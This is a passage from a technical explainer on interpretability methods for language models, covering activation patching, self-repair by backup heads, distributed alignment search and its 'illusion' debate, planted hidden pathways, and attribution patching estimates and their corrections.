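In GPT-2 small, this ranked a documented backup name mover above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 50% for chance.

Gong and colleagues also found that the backups are partly active from the start. Their combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 in the intact model to 1.68 after the name movers were removed, while the whole model's logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. When the backups were held at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so their response does support the answer. The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. Across twelve tests on four mechanisms, the scores agreed with directly measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method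 also works only if someone has already found $S$.

### The extra term in noising

Backups and dependencies both make noising and denoising give different results. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derived the size of this difference from four outputs. Let $a$ be the clean prompt, $a'$ the corrupted prompt, and $M(a)$ and $M(a')$ the activations that component $M$ computes on them.

| Output | Prompt | Activation of $M$ |
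|---|---|---|
| $Y(a)$ | clean | clean |
| $Y(a')$ | corrupted | corrupted |
| $Y(a, M(a'))$ | clean | corrupted (noising) |
| $Y(a', M(a))$ | corrupted | clean (denoising) |

Denoising gives the pure indirect effect, and noising gives what they call the natural indirect effect:

$$\text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

Subtracting the first from the second leaves the interaction term:

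$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

So NIE = PIE + INT. Both effects measure the result of changing $M$ from its corrupted to its clean activation, but the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt in noising and on the corrupted prompt in denoising. The interaction is positive when clean information elsewhere increases $M$'s effect and negative when it reduces it.

The next table applies this to component A in the earlier AND and OR tables, to the Poland example, and to a head that adds 1 to the output while a later neuron subtracts 0.7 times whatever the head adds.

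| Case | $Y(a)$ | $Y(a')$ | $Y(a, M(a'))$ | $Y(a', M(a))$ | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| A OR B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Poland | 4 | −4 | −1 | 2 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| Head with an opposing neuron | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

In the last row, noising and denoising both give 0.3, although the head's direct effect is 1. A neuron that opposes the head in strict proportion therefore cancels most of the head's direct effect without creating any interaction. Comparing either result with direct logit attribution would reveal this kind of self-repair, but comparing the two results with each other would not.

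### Why the interaction is hard to avoid

Right after a head writes to the residual stream, the stream is $r + h$, where $h$ is the head's output and $r$ is everything else, including the outputs of other heads in the same layer. Patching the head replaces $h$ and leaves $r$ unchanged, so $r$ is a bypass, a route for information about the prompt to get around the patched component. Every head and MLP layer in a transformer has a bypass because each adds its output to the residual stream. Patching the entire residual stream at every position would leave no bypass, but from that point on the patched run would just be a copy of the run that supplied the patch.

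The later layers then process $r$ and $h$ together. Let $\Psi$ be the function that turns the residual stream at this point into the measured output. If $\Psi$ is linear, the effects of changing $r$ and $h$ simply add, and the interaction is zero. Otherwise it depends on how strongly $\Psi$ curves:

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, $\delta_B$ is the same difference for the bypass, and $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the region between the four runs. If the stream is a single number and $\Psi(z) = z^2$, the interaction is $2\,\delta_M \delta_B$, so halving both differences cuts it to a quarter. Similar clean and corrupted prompts usually produce small differences, and therefore little interaction.

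$\Psi$ also includes the output metric, so measuring probability instead of logit difference can itself add an interaction.

The rankings of heads by noising and denoising fit this account on several tasks. Their correlation fell as low as 0.15 on the John and Mary task. On a task about singular and plural verbs, where the two prompts differ in one word, the rank correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.996. It was only 0.10 when GPT-2 XL had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The similarity of the prompts also explains why Vig and colleagues saw almost no interaction in their gender bias study when they changed only "she" to "he".

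Researchers often test localisation methods on small transformers compiled from a program, because they know in advance which component does what. Tracr, the usual compiler, stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A component and its bypass can interact only if a later operation combines them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 such programs and found practically no interaction in 99 of them. A method could therefore find every component in these models and still fail on a trained language model, where interactions are common.

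### What each ranking misses

To see which heads the interaction affects, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of John and Mary sentences, using three unrelated names in the corrupted versions. In the table, L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, and ranks run from most helpful to most harmful.

| Head | Role | PIE (rank) | INT | NIE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
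| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition head | −0.021 (133) | +1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| L5H5 | Induction head | 0.020 (19) | +1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| L4H11 | Previous-token head | 0.001 (62) | +0.451 | 0.451 (7) |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | +0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

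Noising underrates the name movers, the heads that copy the name. L9H9 has by far the largest pure effect, but the interaction cancels almost 90% of it. L9H6, another name mover, ranks third from last under noising, so a researcher who used only noising would list it among the most harmful heads in the model. Noising also moves the four backup heads that behave most like name movers from ranks between 4 and 12 to ranks between 15 and 128.

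Denoising misses the heads that direct the name movers' attention. L8H6 and L5H5 are the two most important heads by noising, yet they have almost no pure effect. Restoring L5H5's clean output gives the later heads the position of the repeated name, but the corrupted prompt has replaced Mary and John with Alice, Bob and Carol. The name movers then copy one of these new names, so the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" barely changes.

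A more similar corrupted prompt would shrink the interaction and make the two rankings more alike, but that isn't always an improvement. When the corrupted prompts only swap the two names, noising leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26. This is probably because a full swap keeps the repeated name in the same position, so the induction heads carry the same position signal in both runs. The rankings then agree partly because both leave out the same heads.

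### Removing heads in groups

Single-head effects also don't predict what happens when several heads are replaced together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with the same heads' outputs on the corrupted prompts, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. Doing this to all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing all 144 had a smaller effect than replacing the 26 on 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

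Replacing every head removes all information about the names from the last position, so the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" should average zero. Replacing only the circuit leaves 118 heads that still respond to the original sentence, and these push the model towards the wrong name. The effect of these heads therefore depends on the circuit. Replacing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 if the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 if the circuit has already been replaced.

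The same comparison for smaller groups shows which heads depend on each other. In all 36 pairs, an S-inhibition head mattered less once a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head was removed. This is expected if the heads work in a chain, since removing a second head does less damage once the chain is already broken.

Three of the four backup name movers that resemble name movers had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, so they seem to be weaker name movers that work all the time. The effect of another backup, L10H2, grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed, and L11H2 went from harming the answer (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). So we can't tell from a single head's negative interaction whether that head takes over from the name movers.

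MLP layers can back each other up too. On the task about years, removing the second MLP layer of GPT-2 small lowered the measure by 0.374, and removing the third lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum of the two separate drops.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue for using the interaction as a diagnostic rather than trying to eliminate it from patching results. A large value is a sign that a head's apparent importance depends on the choice of prompts, and that ranking heads one at a time may miss part of the mechanism. Calculating the interaction requires no extra runs for anyone who does both noising and denoising, because they already have all four outputs.

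Inferring a mechanism from the value is harder. Induction heads help the model and negative name movers harm it, yet both have positive interactions. Removing an S-inhibition head makes an induction head matter less and a negative name mover less harmful. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could tell these cases apart because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the heads do, partly by removing them in groups. In a model that nobody has studied this closely, a large interaction is a reason to start removing heads together, but its sign alone won't show which ones to remove.

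## When a patch gives the right answer for the wrong reason

A patch can change the output exactly as the researcher predicted even though the model never uses the patched activation in that way. This is the opposite of the error that backups can cause, which is to hide a component that matters. The later layers process whatever state the patch creates, including off-distribution states that no ordinary input would produce. Such a state can activate a pathway that is inactive on normal text, and the output alone doesn't show which pathway produced it.

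Noise corruption is an obvious source of such states, but swapping real activations can create them too. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric proof. Suppose a component has two neurons and its normal states fill a disc of radius $r$ around zero. One prompt gives the state $(r, 0)$ and another gives $(0, r)$. Combining the first neuron's value from the first prompt with the second neuron's value from the second gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, about $1.4r$ from the centre. The same problem arises for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the neurons. In the paper's experiments, three common kinds of intervention all moved states away from the distribution of normal states.

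### Patching a direction

A component's activation usually holds several pieces of information, and an ordinary patch replaces them all. Subspace patching replaces only part of the activation. In the earlier experiment on reliance on context, the researchers set the value along one direction themselves, but the value can also come from another prompt. For a direction $v$ of length one, patching from prompt $A$ into prompt $B$ gives

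$$h' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

Researchers patch directions because information often doesn't line up with single neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers "true" only if both are 1. Its two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

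$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

The network answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. Suppose a researcher runs it on (0, 1) and copies in the first neuron's activation from (1, 1). If that neuron held the first input, the answer would become "true". But the sum is only 1.54, so the network still answers "false". Undoing the rotation gives two coordinates that equal $x_1$ and $x_2$. Replacing the first with its value from (1, 1) and rotating back produces exactly the state for (1, 1), whose sum is 1.88, so the network answers "true".

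In a real model nobody knows the right rotation, so Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn it. The researcher first proposes an algorithm that the model might use and picks one of the algorithm's variables. DAS then rotates the states from two runs, swaps a chosen number of coordinates and rotates the result back. It compares the model's output with the algorithm's output when the chosen variable is swapped in the same way. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, but not the model's weights, to make the two outputs match as often as possible. The share of swaps for which they match is called the interchange intervention accuracy. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) later introduced Boundless DAS, which also learns how many coordinates to swap.

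Even with a perfect score, it can be unclear what the coordinates represent. Geiger and colleagues reached 100% on a task about whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Further tests showed that the coordinates held separate representations of the two words, not the entailment relation they had seemed to represent.

### An unread coordinate and a silent one

DAS selects a direction only by its effect on the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that it can therefore select a direction the model doesn't use.

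Two dimensions are enough to see how. Suppose a component's activation is $(a, b)$. The first coordinate is 1 if the prompt says London and −1 if it says Rome, but no later component reads it. The second is 0 on every prompt, but a positive value would make later components raise the logit of "London". A researcher patches from the London prompt, with state $(1, 0)$, into the Rome prompt, with state $(-1, 0)$:

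| Patched part | Resulting state | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | $(1, 0)$ | None |
| Second coordinate | $(-1, 0)$ | None |
| Whole activation | $(1, 0)$ | None |
| Diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | $(0, 1)$ | Raises "London" |

The two states have projections of $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ on the diagonal, a difference of $\sqrt{2}$. Moving the Rome state that far along the diagonal adds $(1, 1)$ to it and gives $(0, 1)$. The prompts differ in the first coordinate, but the patch affects the output through the second. The model now behaves as if later layers had received information about London from the component, although on ordinary prompts they receive no information about the city from it.

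Makelov and colleagues call the first kind of direction causally disconnected and the second kind dormant. They prove that, under these conditions, a patch has the largest effect when it weights the two equally. A search that maximises the effect will therefore tend to find the diagonal.

MLP layers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but only 768 output dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron activations can't affect its output.

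### An MLP layer between two groups of heads

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in the John and Mary task. In GPT-2 small, the layer 8 MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers that use those heads' position signal, but it had contributed little in earlier patching experiments. They used DAS to find one direction in the MLP's neuron activations and one in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and measured the percentage of the logit difference that this removed. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and above 100% the wrong name tends to have the higher logit.

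| Patched part | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

(For the residual stream, they counted a direction as disconnected if it has no effect on the name movers' queries.)

The direction in the MLP layer loses most of its effect without the part that later components can't read, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. The direction in the residual stream keeps its effect in both tests. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream a safer place to search because, unlike an MLP layer, it has no bypass. They measured all these effects on new names and sentence templates, so overfitting probably doesn't explain the MLP result. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the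 MLP layer's weights with random matrices, so DAS can make a layer that has learned nothing look like part of the circuit.

They expect this to be common. If one head writes a feature to the residual stream and a later head reads it, every MLP layer in between takes that feature as input, so some disconnected direction in each layer's neurons will probably track it. The layer's output matrix can also write in nearly any direction, including the one the later head reads. A misleading patch needs only these two conditions, so it can occur whether or not the layer takes part in the task.

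The same reasoning may explain why edits to a fact's weights can work in layers where causal tracing finds no sign of the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention on a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention stopped working. So the edit can create a new pathway through a layer that had nothing to do with the fact. Their range doesn't include layer 18, where Meng and colleagues found that edits generalised best.

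### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), the developers of DAS accept that this geometry will be common but reject the word "illusion", calling such directions "simply facts about how networks work". In their own experiments, which gave similar results, swaps produced the predicted output about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer.

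Their first objection is that removing the disconnected part can make a good direction look bad. They use a toy network from the original paper, which takes a number $x$, computes the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$. The third neuron carries the signal, and patching it from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ changes the output from 1 to 5. But the third neuron's direction has a disconnected part, and patching with only the remainder, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, gives 1.8, which is just 20% of the original effect.

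This result depends on using the remainder at its reduced length. The formula for subspace patching requires a direction of length one, and rescaling the remainder to that length gives an output of 5, which preserves the whole effect. The rescaled test doesn't support Makelov and colleagues either, because in this network the direction they consider illusory would also pass. The output depends on only one direction of the hidden state, and the remainder always points along it.

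Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. They treat 4% accuracy as a failure to find anything, since DAS had reached around 85% in a study of Alpaca, a larger model. They point out that the logit difference can halve without changing the answer, as when the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. In the actual task, however, GPT-2 small starts with a logit difference of about 3.5. Removing 46.7% of it cuts the odds in favour of the right name from about 33:1 to about 6:1, which is a large effect for one direction in one layer.

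Their criticism of the experiments on factual recall is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that always produces "Rome" would pass this test but reveal little about how the model recalls locations in general.

The remaining disagreement is about how to describe the MLP layer. In the two-dimensional example, the other diagonal, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, tracks the city just as well as the first. The two diagonals have opposite effects on the output, which cancel on ordinary prompts. One could therefore say that the component carries the city in two channels and the patch changes only one. Makelov and colleagues find this description less plausible for real models, because it would require strong signals to cancel almost exactly in many MLP layers and because random weights produce the same pattern.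 Under either description, the MLP layer is not a useful part of the circuit, since patching the whole layer shows that its net contribution is close to zero.

### Harmless and harmful states

An off-distribution activation can still lead to a correct conclusion. Grant and colleagues call a departure from normal states harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. For example, if later layers depend only on the sign of a number, changing it from 2 to 7 doesn't change their output, even if 7 never occurs on normal inputs. The researchers call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs but affects the output after an intervention.

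They construct a small network that shows both outcomes. It takes a state with four numbers and computes three units:

$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$

$$u_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network answers A if the sum of the units is positive and B otherwise. To change the answer from B to A, a researcher adds the average A state minus the average B state, which is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$.

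| State | Input | $u_1, u_2, u_3$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First normal A | $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
| Second normal A | $(0, 1, 1, 0)$ | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
| First normal B | $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| Second normal B | $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| First B after the shift | $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$ | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the shift | $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5)$ | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |

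The intervention gives the right answer on both B states, so a researcher who looked only at the answers would count two successes. In the first case, the answer depends entirely on $u_3$, which is zero on every normal input. In the second, the intervention activates $u_1$, which also produces the answer on a normal A input.

A hidden pathway can also stay unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a context signal and a third answer, C. After the intervention on the first B state, the network switches to C once the signal passes 0.75, whereas on normal states it switches only above 1.25. Tests with signals below 0.75 would miss this side effect, and nobody can test every context.

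Whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim. Control through a pathway the model doesn't normally use is a serious problem for the claim that the model uses a direction to produce its ordinary answers, but not for the weaker claim that the direction can control the output.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues change the search to penalize patched states for being far from the average of normal states with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched states closer to normal ones without lowering the accuracy of Boundless DAS. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and that they have no general way to tell harmful departures from normal states from harmless ones.

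### Planting hidden pathways

Liu and Chen (2026) made the problem testable in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to real models. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. One task was to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and the other was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

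Each planted unit measures the input to a later MLP layer along some direction and fires only above a threshold. Liu and Chen set the threshold just above the highest value on any of their prompts, so the units don't fire and the models answer as before. A patch that pushes that value past the threshold makes the unit fire. Liu and Chen can switch the pathways off to find which successful patches depend on them. If the answer flips back, the patch succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

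There were four kinds of pathway. Some were new units that wrote directly to the output, some acted through one existing neuron, and some acted through 64. The hardest to detect acted through 128 existing neurons while keeping each one within its normal range, so only the combination was unusual.

Liu and Chen first tested, across 1,405,500 interventions, whether distance from normal states identifies patches that give the right answer through the wrong mechanism. They scored each distance measure by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one. Guessing scores 0.5. On the gender task, two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 across all models and kinds of pathway, so the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to normal states than the genuine ones. On the agreement task, the same measures never scored above 0.62.

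Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change flip the decision, while a patch that works for the right reason often needs a larger change. This depends partly on how strong they made the pathways, so hidden pathways in other models might not score below chance. Still, the result shows that a patched state can look normal and work for the wrong reason.

This is a problem for tools that rely on distance. *reward-lens* uses a third measure, Mahalanobis distance, to flag patched activations that lie far from normal ones, and labels them pernicious if they also have a large effect. In Liu and Chen's tests, this measure scored between 0.28 and 0.82. Also checking the size of the effect may not help much, since a genuine patch should have a large effect too.

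### A test further downstream

Liu and Chen propose looking at the layers after the patch instead. They first record the normal range of every later MLP neuron at the last token, using ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer. They then repeat the patched run, but force each neuron to stay within its range. If $D$ is the logit difference in the patched run and $D_{\text{clamped}}$ is the logit difference with the neurons held in range, the score is

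$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \text{sign}(D)\,(D - D_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median normal } |D|}$$

HPC stands for hidden-pathway contribution. If a patch gives a logit difference of 4, clamping reduces it to 1, and the normal median is 3, the score is (4 − 1) / 3 = 1. A score of 1 means that out-of-range activity contributed as much to the patched decision as the entire logit difference in a typical normal decision.

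For the first three kinds of pathway, this test separated patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism from genuine successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 in every model. Liu and Chen treat this result as a sanity check, because these pathways push single neurons out of range, which is what the test measures. When every neuron stayed in its normal range, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A version of the test that first moves the later activations towards nearby normal combinations reached 0.73 to 0.85 on most tasks in those models, but only 0.48 on the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B.

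They also tested whether DAS would use the planted pathways. On the gender task, when the pathways could push neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes got more than half of their decision margin from the pathways. On the agreement task, the share varied from under 1% in GPT-2 small to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. High interchange intervention accuracy is therefore weak evidence when an easier route to the same output exists.

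In GPT-2 small, penalising unusual activity in later layers cut the share of gender-task successes that depended mainly on the planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. It also lowered the success rate by 6 to 11 percentage points. The penalty didn't fix the problem when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the main directions of variation and from the direction it had found in the unmodified model. With the penalty, this restricted search succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes on the gender task still depended mainly on the planted pathways.

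### How often models without planted pathways are affected

Planted pathways don't show how often patches go wrong in unmodified models, so Liu and Chen applied their test to those models and counted the successful patches that scored above 1. For ordinary patches and standard DAS, at most 0.8% did in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none did in Qwen2.5-7B. Even when a search in Pythia-6.9B was barred from using one main direction of variation and the usual DAS direction, none of its 2,232 successful patches scored above 1. This fits the view of Wu and colleagues that a search can succeed in an unexpected place because the genuine signal extends there.

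Qwen2.5-7B gave a different result under restricted search. On the agreement task, 49 of 154 successes scored above 1 when the search was barred from one main direction of variation, and 47 of 155 did when it was barred from four. All of these were at the last token, where patching the whole state produced none. They make up about 30% of the successes, but the search succeeded on only about 6% of examples. They also involved normally active neurons that had moved outside their usual range, not normally silent ones. Liu and Chen call them candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism, and clamping can exaggerate the dependence if later layers react to the clamping.

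The low figures for the other models have limits too. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold detected 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when they didn't. Liu and Chen also patched only the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had predicted the most trouble inside MLP layers and recommended the residual stream as a safer place to patch, so the low rates don't contradict their prediction.

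### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

DAS searches only over rotations, which assumes that the model stores each variable in a linear subspace. Evidence is growing that models store some information in other ways, which is a reason to allow more flexible maps. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a perfect match is uninformative if there is no limit on the map.

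They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The main conditions are that different inputs always lead to different internal states and that every layer has some state that leads to each possible output. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify the input from the network's internal state, compute what the algorithm would output after a swap, and select a state that makes the network produce that output. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only converts the selected state into an output.

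Sutter and colleagues tested this on the John and Mary task with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm stores whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. A flexible map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on new examples in models with random weights, which can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a flexible map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage. A linear map came close only when the model was fully trained.

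Even with a flexible map, one of the three algorithms stayed at about 50% accuracy on a simpler task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, probably because the map was still too small. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs.

Restricting the search to linear maps avoids the trivial matches but may miss variables that the model stores in another form. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be, a problem that researchers never solved for probes either. A good match also doesn't show that the algorithm is the only one that fits, since *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that many algorithms can match the same network. A useful comparison is to run the same search on a copy of the model with random weights. If the accuracy is just as high there,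 it comes from the map and isn't evidence of what the model has learned.

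## Screening many components and confirming the findings

Exact patching takes one run of the model for every component tested, so the number of runs grows quickly with the level of detail. Testing GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads at each position of a 15-token prompt takes 2,160 patched runs per pair of prompts, or 216,000 runs for a hundred pairs. Patching every neuron in a large model is infeasible. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters.

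Researchers often screen all the components with an estimate that takes little compute, then run exact patching only on those with the largest estimated effects. Underestimating a component's effect is worse than overestimating it, because exact patching will correct an overestimate, but a component left off the shortlist is never tested exactly.

### Estimating every patch at once

The usual screen is attribution patching. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, derives it by treating the model as if it responded to each patch in a straight line. Let $M(a)$ be the logit difference on the corrupted prompt when a chosen component has activation $a$ and the later layers recompute. The exact denoising effect is $M(a_{\text{clean}}) - M(a_{\text{corr}})$. The gradient $\nabla M(a_{\text{corr}})$ gives the slope of $M$ for each number in the activation, close to its corrupted value. Multiplying the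 slope by the distance gives the estimate:

$$M(a_{\text{clean}}) - M(a_{\text{corr}}) \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \nabla M(a_{\text{corr}})$$

Suppose a component's activation changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 2)$ and the gradient is $(-0.5, 1)$. The estimated effect is $(-1)(-0.5) + (2)(1) = 2.5$.

The screen uses one forward pass on each prompt to get all the activations, and one backward pass through the corrupted run to get the gradients for every component at once. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole screen takes about as much as four. Nanda estimates a speed-up of about 30,000 times for the heads of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. To estimate noising effects, the gradient is taken on the clean run instead.

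Nanda found that the estimates were decent for small activations such as head outputs but bad for the residual stream, where a patch changes much more at once. He recommends using the method to generate hypotheses, then checking them with exact patching or stricter tests.

### When the slope misleads

Let the output be $f(a) = \max(0, a - 1)$, and let a patch move $a$ from 0 to 3. The true effect is $f(3) - f(0) = 2$, but the slope at 0 is 0, so the estimate is $3 \times 0 = 0$. For the reverse patch, from 3 to 0, the slope is 1, so the estimate is −3, although the true effect is −2. The same component can therefore look irrelevant in a denoising screen and more important than it is in a noising screen.

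Attention has flat regions too. If a head chooses between two positions, its weight on the first is $1/(1 + e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the difference between their attention scores. Moving $s$ from −6 to 6 changes the weight from almost 0 to almost 1, but a linear estimate from the slope at −6 gives a change of only 0.03. Kramár and colleagues found many such misses among queries and keys.

They also found that the gradient estimate misses some components because their direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1.00 and an effect of −0.95 through later layers, for a total of 0.05. If the gradient overstates the size of the second effect by 5%, the estimated total falls to 0.0025, one twentieth of the true value.

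### Repairing the estimates

Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP\*, addresses both problems. For queries and keys, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after them. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes. To disrupt cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates.

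In tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, ordinary attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than the alternatives that didn't use gradients. AtP\* missed fewer of them, and for attention most of the improvement came from recomputing the attention weights. Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP\* for single pairs of prompts. For neurons measured over many prompts, they suggest ordinary attribution patching, because cancellation varies from prompt to prompt and averaging reduces its effect.

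Another repair measures the slope at several points between the two runs and averages the results. In the example above, the slope is 0 for the first third of the way from 0 to 3 and 1 for the rest. The average slope is 2/3, and multiplying by 3 gives the correct effect of 2. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) applies this to connections between components, using inputs that blend the embeddings of the two prompts. All connections share the same blended inputs, so the method needs few passes through the model. Moving only one component's activation between its two values estimates the effect of patching it more directly, but needs separate passes for every component. *Beyond Patching* (2026) still cites flat regions as the reason for averaging slopes.

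Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, instead estimate how the slope changes. With $\delta$ for the change in the activation and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of $M$, their corrected estimate is

$$\nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

For $f(a) = a^2$ and a move from 1 to 3, the slope alone gives an estimated change of 4. The correction adds another 4, and the total of 8 is exact. For $\max(0, a-1)$ and a move from 0 to 3, the true change is 2, but the slope and the correction both give 0 because the function is flat around 0. Splitting the move into five equal steps and using the slope at the start of each gives 1.8.

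Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Slopes averaged at ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, John and Mary | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
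| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, John and Mary | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too costly |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | too costly |

The one-step correction doubled the error in Pythia-410M, where the patches were too large for the correction. On factual recall, no method brought the error below 30% in any of the five models tested, so the results of a screen for components that recall facts need especially thorough checking.

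They also found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch. Correcting only the nearest nonlinear step, as AtP\* does for attention weights, would leave much of this error. They didn't include AtP\* in the comparison, though, so the table has no results for it.

Correcting only the estimates whose second term is large relative to the first saves computation. In the John and Mary task, this rule flagged head L4H11, which exact patching ranked 7th but attribution patching ranked 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th. On GPT-2 small, correcting only the flagged heads gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation.

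In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use exact patches of some components to correct the estimates for the others. Within a prompt, the errors for different components tend to have the same sign. Zhang et al. therefore patch a small sample of components from across the range of estimates, find the median error, and add it to every estimate they haven't checked. They use the remaining exact patches on the components with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, with exact patches for 256 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates.

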